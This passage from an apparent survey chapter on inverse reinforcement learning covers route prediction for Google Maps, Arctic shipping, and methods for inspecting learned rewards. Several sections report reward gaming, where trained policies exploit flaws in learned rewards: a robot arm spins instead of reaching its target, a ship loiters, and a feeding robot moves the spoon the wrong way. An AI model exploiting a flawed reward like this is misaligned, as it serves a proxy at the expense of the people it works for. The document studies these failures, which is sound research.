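Each region of the world has its own parameters. If the network's layers are fully connected, the counts imply about 20 inputs per segment, close to the 22 feature counts that Ziebart and colleagues used for Pittsburgh's taxis.

Barnes and colleagues also introduced a new planner, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). It models the driver's first H steps as random choices, as in maximum entropy IRL, and the rest of the trip as the best remaining route, which requires much less computation. Setting H to zero gives maximum margin planning, and an unlimited H gives maximum entropy IRL. H = 10 gave the best results and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

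A limited horizon also keeps the partition function finite. Suppose every junction offers two ways to keep driving, each with cost c. There are then 2ⁿ routes of n segments, each with weight exp(−cn), so without a limit the partition function is finite only if c is above log 2, about 0.69. At lower costs, the many long routes outweigh the short ones and the loss becomes infinite. Barnes and colleagues had this problem in maximum entropy training whenever costs came close to zero. They prove that, for a linear reward, the weights that keep the partition function finite form a convex set, so training only has to stay inside one connected region, but they have no such result for a neural network.

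The table gives the percentage of driving trips for which the best route under the learned reward matched the driver's route exactly. Without learning, the fastest route matched on 40.34% of trips, and the best route under the hand-tuned cost matched on 42.74%.

| Planner | Linear | Network | One number per segment | Network and segment numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARCH | 42.44 | 42.41 | 48.53 | 46.82 |
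| Bayesian IRL | 45.24 | 46.17 | 49.00 | 49.88 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.21 | 45.44 | 49.22 | 50.07 |
| RHIP | 45.52 | 46.26 | 49.26 | 50.30 |

Under RHIP, learning linear weights improved on the hand-tuned cost by 2.78 percentage points, and replacing the linear reward with the network added another 0.74. That second gain is unlikely to be due to chance with this many trips, but it is small. Under LEARCH, the network added nothing for driving, and it made the reward with segment numbers worse. Changing the planner from LEARCH to RHIP improved the linear reward by 3.08 points, about four times what the network added under RHIP.

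Results are similar on other measures of route quality. Under RHIP, the network's routes overlapped with the drivers' slightly less than the linear reward's did (0.6955 against 0.6965, where 1 is a perfect match). For mopeds and other two-wheelers, exact matches rose only from 49.43% to 50.00%.

The network helped more with likelihood. Under RHIP, the negative log-likelihood of the driving trips fell from 3.93 with the linear reward to 3.59 with the network. The segment numbers alone did much worse, at 26.75, despite their good accuracy. Adding the network lowered this to 2.88, the best result of any method.

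A likely reason for the mismatch is the scale of the costs. In the earlier example, 70, 20 and 10% of drivers choose routes A, B and C. If every cost were ten times larger, A would still be the best route and match 70% of trips, but the average negative log-likelihood would rise from 0.80 to 4.45 because the model would give almost no probability to B and C. An app that recommends one route needs only the ranking, while a traffic forecaster also needs the probabilities, so the network is more useful to the forecaster.

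The small gain in accuracy is limited evidence about deep rewards in general, for several reasons. Predicted travel time is already close to what many drivers want to minimise, so a nonlinear function has little room to improve on it. The network was also small, with eighteen hidden units per layer. To save computation, the researchers merged segments that have only one way onward and added up their features. This is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a network, although accuracy barely changed when they tested it. Most importantly, the network received good engineered features rather than raw inputs such as street images, so the study tests only what nonlinearity adds to such features. It added less than one percentage point of accuracy for drivers under every planner.

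### One number for every road segment

The segment numbers account for more than half of the 7.56-point accuracy gain in Google Maps under RHIP, whether they are added before or after the network. Added first to the hand-tuned cost, they raised accuracy by 6.52 points, and the network then added 1.04. When the network was added first, it raised accuracy by 3.52 points, most of which a linear reward also achieves, and the segment numbers then added 4.04.

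This reward is a lookup table, and Pittsburgh's 13,000 trips were far too few to fill such a table. Google's 110 million training routes, at roughly 100 segments each, could supply an average of about 30 passes per parameter. On segments with few or no trips, the penalty keeps the table's value near zero, so the reward comes almost entirely from the features.

If a town builds a bypass, the values specific to its segments start at zero, so the route predictions for it depend only on the features. Barnes and colleagues split their two weeks of trips by date, so the training and test trips use the same roads. That is a fair test for a map service that handles the same roads every day, but it doesn't measure generalisation, which is usually why IRL researchers want a reward.

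Feature-based rewards can be applied to new roads, but Barnes and colleagues found that they lost accuracy in another region, which they interpret as a sign of local preferences. Drivers in different regions may well have different preferences, but the features may also mean different things, for example if predicted travel times are less reliable in one region. These explanations are hard to separate without knowing the true reward. For a service that already has data from every region, training a separate reward for each is enough.

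Some of the numbers learned for individual segments corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the database listed a road as private because it has a gate, so the hand-tuned cost favored a long, narrow detour. The gate is never closed, and local drivers went through it, so training gave that segment a large positive correction. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although flexible posts block it, and training gave that segment a large negative correction.

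A reward built from the listed features could have made the Nottingham correction only by raising the reward for private roads across the region. The correction makes up for a mistake in the map data rather than showing that drivers prefer a gated lane. Barnes and colleagues found their examples by looking for the road segments with the largest learned numbers, so these cases are not typical, but a map company can use the same search to find mistakes.

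The worldwide driving model combined the network with the segment numbers and took 1.4 years of GPU time to train. It matched 49.58% of trips exactly, against 42.83% for the hand-tuned cost, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, in the smaller test area, the relative improvement was 24.1%. No linear reward was trained worldwide, so the headline figures combine the effects of learning, the network and the segment numbers.

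Their reason for learning a reward instead of a policy is also practical. The system can compute and store the reward for each segment once, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can then find a route for any request. A policy would have to choose every turn for every destination. This advantage applies to both linear and deep rewards, since even a slow network computes the rewards before the user asks for a route.

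### Ships in Arctic ice

In the Canadian Arctic, a neural network reward did much better than a linear one, at least on one measure. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers over nine summer seasons. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide, and described each situation by 20 features: five for wind, waves and ice, six for position relative to the destination, and nine for the ship. No ship appears in both the training set and the main test set.

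Their linear baseline is a maximum entropy method, and their main nonlinear reward is a version of AIRL with two layers of 256 units. A third model adds a *latent context*, a short list of numbers meant to capture the crew's habits, which a network infers from three other voyages by the same ship. They judge each reward by how well the model predicts each move (likelihood), by the quality of the complete route a planner produces from the reward (route quality), and by how often a new policy trained on the frozen reward reaches the destination (transfer).

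| Reward | Log-likelihood per move (higher is better) | Complete routes | New policy reaches the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.76 | 0.77 times the real length | 17.5% |
| Nonlinear | −1.49 | 12 to 14 times the real length | 59.1% |
| Nonlinear with latent context | −1.62 | 12 to 14 times the real length | 59.2% |

Choosing at random among the possible moves gives a log-likelihood of −1.90 and reaches the destination on 8.9% of voyages. The nonlinear reward predicts moves clearly better than the linear reward, raising the typical probability of the move a ship made from about 17% to 22%. This is a relative improvement of 30%, or 51% if every ship counts equally. The nonlinear reward does better on 36 of the 41 test ships and avoids the linear reward's worst failures.

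That ranking reverses for complete routes. The linear reward's routes were an average of 45.6 km from the real ones at the point of greatest separation, while the nonlinear reward's routes were 12 to 14 times the correct length. Adding the latent context barely changed the routes, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues attribute the failure to the form of the nonlinear reward.

Even the linear reward's routes follow the right corridor but never reach the destination. The same weakness ruins its transfer score. A new policy trained on the linear reward at first reached the destination on up to 38.5% of voyages, then got worse as it learned to loiter in cells with a high reward. Barnes and colleagues' linear reward produced usable routes, so linearity is not necessarily the cause. They allowed only rewards of zero or less, which means waiting can never increase the total reward.

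The transfer score is also lenient, because it counts every arrival, however indirect the route. Since distance to the destination is one of the features, a reward that rises as the ship gets closer could score well without containing anything about ice. The policies trained on the nonlinear rewards did arrive by less direct routes than the real ships.

The gain in likelihood can't be attributed to nonlinearity alone either, because the linear reward depends only on the state and is trained with exact planning, while the nonlinear one also depends on the action and is trained adversarially. The main version of the nonlinear reward uses the discriminator's output directly, without AIRL's separate term for the policy's own probability, which makes it closer to GAIL. A frozen GAIL discriminator transferred about as well as this version, at 61.7%. The original form of AIRL, with a state-only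 reward and a separate shaping term, reached 80.9%, which is consistent with Fu and colleagues' argument for separating the reward from the shaping term.

The nonlinear reward's gain here doesn't seem to come from its ability to let a ship's size change how much ice matters. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues removed all nine ship features, the nonlinear reward's log-likelihood improved slightly, from −1.492 to −1.447. In the ice-free Gulf of St. Lawrence, its advantage over the linear reward shrank from 30% to 8.5%. The absence of ice may explain the drop, but that test also lacked all the weather features and used only one training run.

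### Reading preferences from trip records

On the Arctic voyages, a recurrent network that predicts the next move from the voyage so far reached a log-likelihood of −0.82, much better than any of the rewards. It would be the better choice if prediction were the only aim, but it contains no reward to re-optimise for a season with different ice. Held-out prediction can show that a reward is bad, but a good score is weak evidence that the reward is right.

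A real preference can also have little effect on average likelihood. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues simulated ships with two opposite preferences for northern water, which accounted for 32% of the variation in the voyages. A model given each ship's preference gained only 0.031 in log-likelihood per move over a model without it, because the preference changed the decision in only a few places. Exact route matching, as used for Google Maps, is more sensitive because one wrong turn makes the whole route count as a failure.

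Trip records also mix what people want with the circumstances they were in. Ships in the Arctic data differed most in speed, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared ships on the same route, even though it had looked like a difference between crews. This helps explain why the latent context, which mainly encoded ship properties the model already had, made predictions worse. Google's trips come from people using the app to navigate, so some of them presumably followed a route that the older cost function had suggested. A model that matches those drivers' choices is therefore partly matching the older cost function.

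The actions a model includes also limit what can be learned from its reward. The Arctic model chooses only a direction, so it can't learn how crews trade speed against safety. *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk* (Pant, 2026) studies that decision with named terms for ice and whale risk. Raising the weight on ice lowered the model's best speed fairly consistently, while raising the weight on whales changed it little. Both results concern risks that a shipping regulator would recognise, though the estimates for whale risk are very uncertain for some groups of vessels.

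A change in the environment would test a learned reward better than more trips of the same kind. When a bridge opens or closes, researchers could freeze a reward learned beforehand and check whether it predicts drivers' new routes. According to Cao and colleagues' theory, rewards that predict the same routes on the old road network can predict different routes on the new one. Segment numbers would give no information about a new bridge, so the test would also show how much the features and the network had learned about roads in general.

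## What inspection of learned rewards shows

Barnes and colleagues found the Nottingham gate by inspecting the learned reward rather than waiting for a bad route. Inspection can catch faults that testing on held-out trips misses, as long as a person can interpret the reward.

### Reading the weights of a linear reward

A linear reward looks easy to read because each weight belongs to one named feature, but the weights can only be interpreted with their units. In the three-route example, the drivers' reward falls by 1.95 per kilometre and by another 1.60 per unpaved kilometre, so they would accept about 0.8 km of extra paved road to avoid one unpaved kilometre. If the engineer had measured distance in metres, the 1.95 would be 0.00195.

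Correlated features make weights much less informative. Suppose the engineer adds travel time in minutes, and all traffic moves at 60 km/h, so every trip takes as many minutes as it has kilometres. The demonstrations then determine only the sum of the two weights, 1.95. If both start at zero, they end at 0.975 each, because they receive the same gradient at every step. If distance starts at 1 and time at 0, they end at 1.475 and 0.475. Both pairs of weights predict the same routes at 60 km/h, but their rewards will differ once a motorway lets drivers go faster. Someone reading the equal weights might also conclude that unpaved road matters more than length.

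A missing feature distorts the weights on the features that remain. If the engineer leaves out unpaved length and fits the maximum entropy model to distance alone, the weight on distance falls from 1.95 to 0.15, even though the drivers dislike distance as much as before. Many of them choose 4 km of paved road over a 3 km route that is partly unpaved, and the model can fit these choices only with a low weight on distance.

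People may not understand what a reward implies even when its weights are right. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that researchers had no comprehensive way to assess this understanding. Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compares many explanation techniques in scenarios of varying complexity. According to Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Sanneman and Shah studied linear rewards and measured how well the explanations worked and how much mental effort they took.

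*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* reports a related experiment with planners that optimise a weighted sum of several objectives. Explaining the trade-offs behind a plan made people significantly better at judging whether the planner's decisions were appropriate. This suggests that people need help understanding the consequences of a weighted sum when its objectives conflict.

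### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

People can't interpret a neural network's parameters individually. Researchers can train a policy on the network's reward and watch what it does, but a poor policy may result from either a bad reward or failed reinforcement learning. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) therefore examined reward networks directly in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using tools that others had developed for image classifiers and policies.

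A *saliency map* shows the gradient of the reward with respect to each input, which is how much the reward would change if that input changed slightly. For large images, Michaud and colleagues instead used *occlusion maps*, which are made by blurring one region at a time and recording how much the output changes. Researchers can use either kind of map to form a hypothesis about what a network is doing, then test it with hand-made inputs.

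One test world is an 11 by 11 greyscale image with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. The network received the images from before and after each move. Computing the true reward requires the earlier image, because the agent hides the block on reaching it. But the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the later image.

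Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. They tested this with images that never occur in the game. When they removed the goal block, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When the agent covered one of two goal blocks, the output was close to 0. With many goal blocks, the output was strongly negative.

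In a new version of the world with a goal in both corners, policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even though the learned rule was wrong. Covering one of the two goal blocks left fewer visible, so it still earned a higher learned reward than covering neither. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

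They found a similar shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game, where the network relied mainly on the score display. The display changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the network could detect the change without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball. Removing the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, yet a policy trained on it still did roughly as well as before. A saliency map can therefore predict that removing a feature will change a reward's outputs, but not whether the change will affect behaviour.

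Michaud and colleagues trained these networks to reproduce the true reward on an expert's moves, rather than to infer it from demonstrations. This is easier than inverse reinforcement learning because the correct answers are available. The networks learned the shortcuts because the data covered a narrow range of situations, and demonstrations have the same limitation.

### Plotting a simpler equivalent reward

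Reward shaping makes a reward harder to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) try to remove the shaping before plotting the reward. They search for the potential whose shaping term makes the reward simplest. Their measures of simplicity include the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The method needs only the reward's outputs, so it works with any kind of network.

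Jenner and Gleave's main test was a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the top right corner. They disguised this reward with potential shaping, using the distance to the goal as the potential. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent five cells away then gets 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4 for a step towards the goal and 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4 for a step away from it. Someone looking at a plot of these numbers would think the agent should avoid the goal. Their method recovered something close to the original reward, even when they used a random potential.

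However, the simplest equivalent reward is not always the true one. The absolute values of the delivery robot's true rewards add up to 14. The absolute values for its advantage function, which is equivalent in the original building, add up to 5.4, the smallest total that shaping can produce. A plot of the advantage function would show a penalty on one door and nothing about deliveries.

Jenner and Gleave also applied the method to rewards that AIRL had learned from simulated demonstrations on the grid. These rewards remained hard to read and differed from the true reward even more than those learned from preferences. Since the method had successfully removed shaping in the other tests, the remaining clutter was probably error rather than shaping. Developers can treat such clutter as a sign that a learned reward may be wrong, even if nobody can tell what the error means.

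### Distances that ignore shaping

If researchers know the true reward, they can also measure how far a learned reward is from it without counting shaping as a difference. Gleave and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2020, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state. EPIC replaces each reward with

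r(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s),

plus a constant. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so the correction cancels the shaping.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards.

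Michaud and colleagues, like Jenner and Gleave, note that comparing a learned reward with the true one helps with benchmarks but not with the tasks that call for reward learning, where nobody can write the true reward down. Jenner and Gleave add that EPIC could still help to compare several learned rewards. The result of a comparison also depends on the chosen transitions, since two rewards can agree on sensible behaviour and disagree on everything else.

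### Surrogate trees and counterfactual trajectories

Another approach is to fit a simple model to the network's outputs and inspect that model instead. According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos (2019) fitted decision trees to a reward function. They ranked the features by importance across all states and for individual states, and argued that the explanation is trustworthy if the two rankings agree.

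Michaud and colleagues object that the simpler model may leave out the faults an audit is meant to find. On ordinary moves in their goal-block world, for example, "no goal block is visible" is true exactly when "the agent has reached the goal" is true. A tree fitted to those moves could contain the correct rule and match every output, while their network still used the wrong one.

Wehner and colleagues show how a network's reward changes when behaviour changes, without modifying the network. Each explanation shows two short trajectories from the same state and the average reward for each. For example, a car that drives straight might get 4, while one that swerves towards the next lane gets 2. From this, a person can guess that the reward penalises swerving.

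One search algorithm explains a learned reward by finding pairs of similar trajectories with very different rewards. It favours varied, realistic and short examples that start at important decisions. It was tested on a reward that AIRL had learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. A second network was then trained on 800 explanations to predict the reward of new trajectories.

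Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, which leaves nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including noise in the learned reward, which often gave different values to apparently similar situations. Explanations from the search still worked much better than randomly generated ones.

No people took part in this test. The second network also needed 46 hand-crafted features, such as the average distance from an object, to describe each trajectory. AIRL had learned the reward without these features, but the researchers needed them to measure how much of the reward their explanations conveyed.

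### Spurious features and what optimisation does with them

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how badly a learned reward can fail because of a spurious feature, even after passing its tests. They learned rewards from preferences between pairs of trajectories, not from demonstrations. They generated the trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, and used a known true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair.

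Tien and colleagues used simulated robots that had to touch a target (Reacher), feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They trained a reward network with two hidden layers on 52,326 pairs, using inputs that contained everything the true reward depends on. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
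|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the new policy, trained on the learned reward, folded the arm and spun it very fast. It averaged 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the new policy scored −42.7 and the other scored −5.6. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, and the bad behaviour came from errors in that reward.

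Saliency maps helped explain the spinning. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the network learned a small positive effect of speed on reward. This effect made little difference at the speeds in the data, but a policy can move the joints much faster, and the effect then outweighs everything else. Interpreting a saliency map therefore also requires knowing how much each input can vary.

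The feeding robot made a different mistake. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving in that direction instead of getting close to the mouth, and the robot pushed the spoon towards the back of the person's head. If the mouth is at position 0 and the spoon starts at −10 cm, moving to −5 cm takes the spoon in the rewarded direction and brings it closer to the mouth. Continuing to +10 cm takes it further in the rewarded direction but also further from the mouth.

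Removing irrelevant inputs improved performance on Reacher almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is necessary for the task. A hand-crafted feature for the distance between the spoon and the mouth would have prevented this mistake, since distance doesn't depend on which side of the mouth the spoon is on.

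A hand-crafted feature helped most in the itch-scratching task. A good scratch requires contact near the right spot, some movement since the last contact, and limited force. The network received all the measurements needed to learn this, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, no irrelevant inputs and error-free preferences. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

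They also used EPIC to compare a small network with a larger one. On the training distribution, the larger network was slightly closer to the true reward, with a distance of 0.210 against 0.233. On the states that the new policies visited, it was farther away, with a distance of 0.707 against 0.598. A distance of 0.707 means that the larger network's reward had essentially no correlation with the true reward on those states. Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution made performance even worse.

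Chance also affects which feature a network learns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with planted spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. When the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the network could learn to reward either reaching the goal or having still water.

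In the version with lava on the grid, standard preference learning scored an average of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues' method, which picks informative trajectories and sorts them into a complete ranking, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. They attribute the difference mainly to how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal. With so few runs, the statistical evidence for their method is weak, but the spread in scores shows that one good run is a poor predictor of the next.

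### What carries over to demonstrations

Tien and colleagues' preference model gives trajectory B a probability of exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) of being preferred to A. This is the maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning model with a partition function that covers only two trajectories, so nothing in training lowers the reward for very fast spinning if no pair contains it.

An exact partition function covers every trajectory, so training would lower any high reward for spinning, which the expert never does. Deep maximum entropy IRL on a small grid prevents such errors in its training environment. Methods that estimate the partition function from samples prevent them only for behaviour that appears in the samples. This is consistent with the poor result when Finn and colleagues trained a new pouring policy on a finished cost. Neither kind of method prevents these errors when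 someone reuses the reward in a new environment.

Demonstrations can also be less informative than preferences about spurious features. Tien and colleagues' preference pairs included trajectories of every quality, while demonstrations usually contain only good behaviour. In the water task, an expert who always walks to the goal and stops never shows that still water elsewhere is worthless, so the learner has to find that out from its own attempts. The success rates in the table therefore don't predict how an IRL method would do on the same tasks, but with both preference learning and IRL, a learned reward can have high test accuracy and still lead to bad behaviour.

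### Rewards built to be readable

Some researchers restrict the reward to a form that people can read, instead of explaining a network afterwards. A decision tree, for example, applies yes-or-no tests to the features and assigns a reward to each final outcome. Wehner and colleagues list several methods that learn rewards as trees or logical rules, and warn that these forms can reduce performance.

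How readable a tree is depends on its features. In Objectworld, the tree needs only two tests, one on the distance to each of the two colours that matter. In Binaryworld, the reward depends on the number of blue cells, so a tree that splits on the nine cells one at a time needs 420 leaves. If an engineer supplies the count as a feature, four leaves are enough.

In GRACE, Sapora and colleagues give a language model expert and random trajectories, and it writes a set of reward functions in Python, which can define their own features. A program scores each function with AIRL's discriminator loss. The language model then receives some of the better functions, along with states they scored incorrectly, and writes corrected versions. This repeats for up to 100 generations. In some experiments, they also trained a policy on the best reward and added the policy's behaviour to the negative examples.

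GRACE learned rewards for 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions, such as to go to a red ball. With eight demonstrations per level, the rewards ranked every expert state in the test data above every negative one. A policy trained with these rewards on many levels at once succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained with the true reward and 31% for GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per level.

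GRACE's code and GAIL's network had different inputs, so comparing them doesn't show that code is better than a network. The code received a grid that already listed the type and colour of every object, while the network had to recognise these from images. Both methods also used only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example, which revealed that success comes at the end.

The results on simulated bodies are closer. The table shows the average true reward over five runs. AIRL and GAIL used 200 demonstrations, and GRACE used GPT-4o as its language model.

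| Body | True reward | GRACE | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,028 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,108 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 4,308 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,512 | 6,521 |

Readable code performed as well or nearly as well on the first three bodies but fell behind on the humanoid, which has the longest list of state variables. Sapora and colleagues think the language model struggled to reason about such long lists of numbers. They also expect code to work poorly when the reward depends on images or sounds, and suggest that the code could call a trained network for those parts.

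GRACE can also infer the wrong goal from the expert's demonstrations. In a level where the agent has to open two doors in order, GRACE often wrote rewards that ignored the order. In another, where the agent has to move two balls to different rooms, GRACE sometimes rewarded the agent for picking them up and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone has to notice that the example is needed.

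### Whether reading the reward helps

Some faults are much easier to find when the reward is written as code. An early BabyAI reward from GRACE gave full reward whenever the target object was no longer visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. This rule was two lines of code with a comment, and a later generation removed it. Michaud and colleagues' goal-block network had nearly the same fault, but uncovering it took a saliency map and several hand-made images.

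A reader can also work out which behavior the later version would encourage. It gives 100 for facing the target and 1/(1 + d) per step otherwise, where d is the distance to the target. An agent that waits beside the target (d = 1) without facing it earns 0.5 per step, or at most 50 in a training episode of 100 steps. Finishing the task therefore earns more, although waiting would earn more in episodes of several hundred steps. Checking a network this way would require many test inputs and still leave some doubt.

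The phone-timer reward gives full marks once the requested time is on the screen, even if the timer isn't running. Only the user can say whether this is right, since they may want to start the timer later or need it running immediately.

Sapora and colleagues didn't test whether people can predict behaviour from the code. Evidence from other kinds of explanation suggests that they may not always be able to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment in which 124 people tried to understand an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants received saliency maps, bars showing the different types of reward the agent expected, both, or neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither.

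A more practical measure is whether an explanation helps people correct the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests this on a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, participants either watch the motion that the current reward produces or are told which feature the earlier demonstrations left unclear. The explanation always names the right feature, so the experiment can measure how much a correct diagnosis helps, regardless of how hard it is to make one.

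GRACE's reward for the hopper shows that a reader can misdiagnose a reward even when all its code is visible. The code refers to the state variables only by number, so a reader has to look up what they measure in the simulator's documentation. The comments describe a "strong bonus" for negative values of variables 0 and 1, because the expert's values are usually negative. But the code adds the negative value itself, which lowers the reward. With all the terms combined, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2. Someone who trusted the comments would expect the policy to keep both variables negative, but these terms are highest when both are zero.
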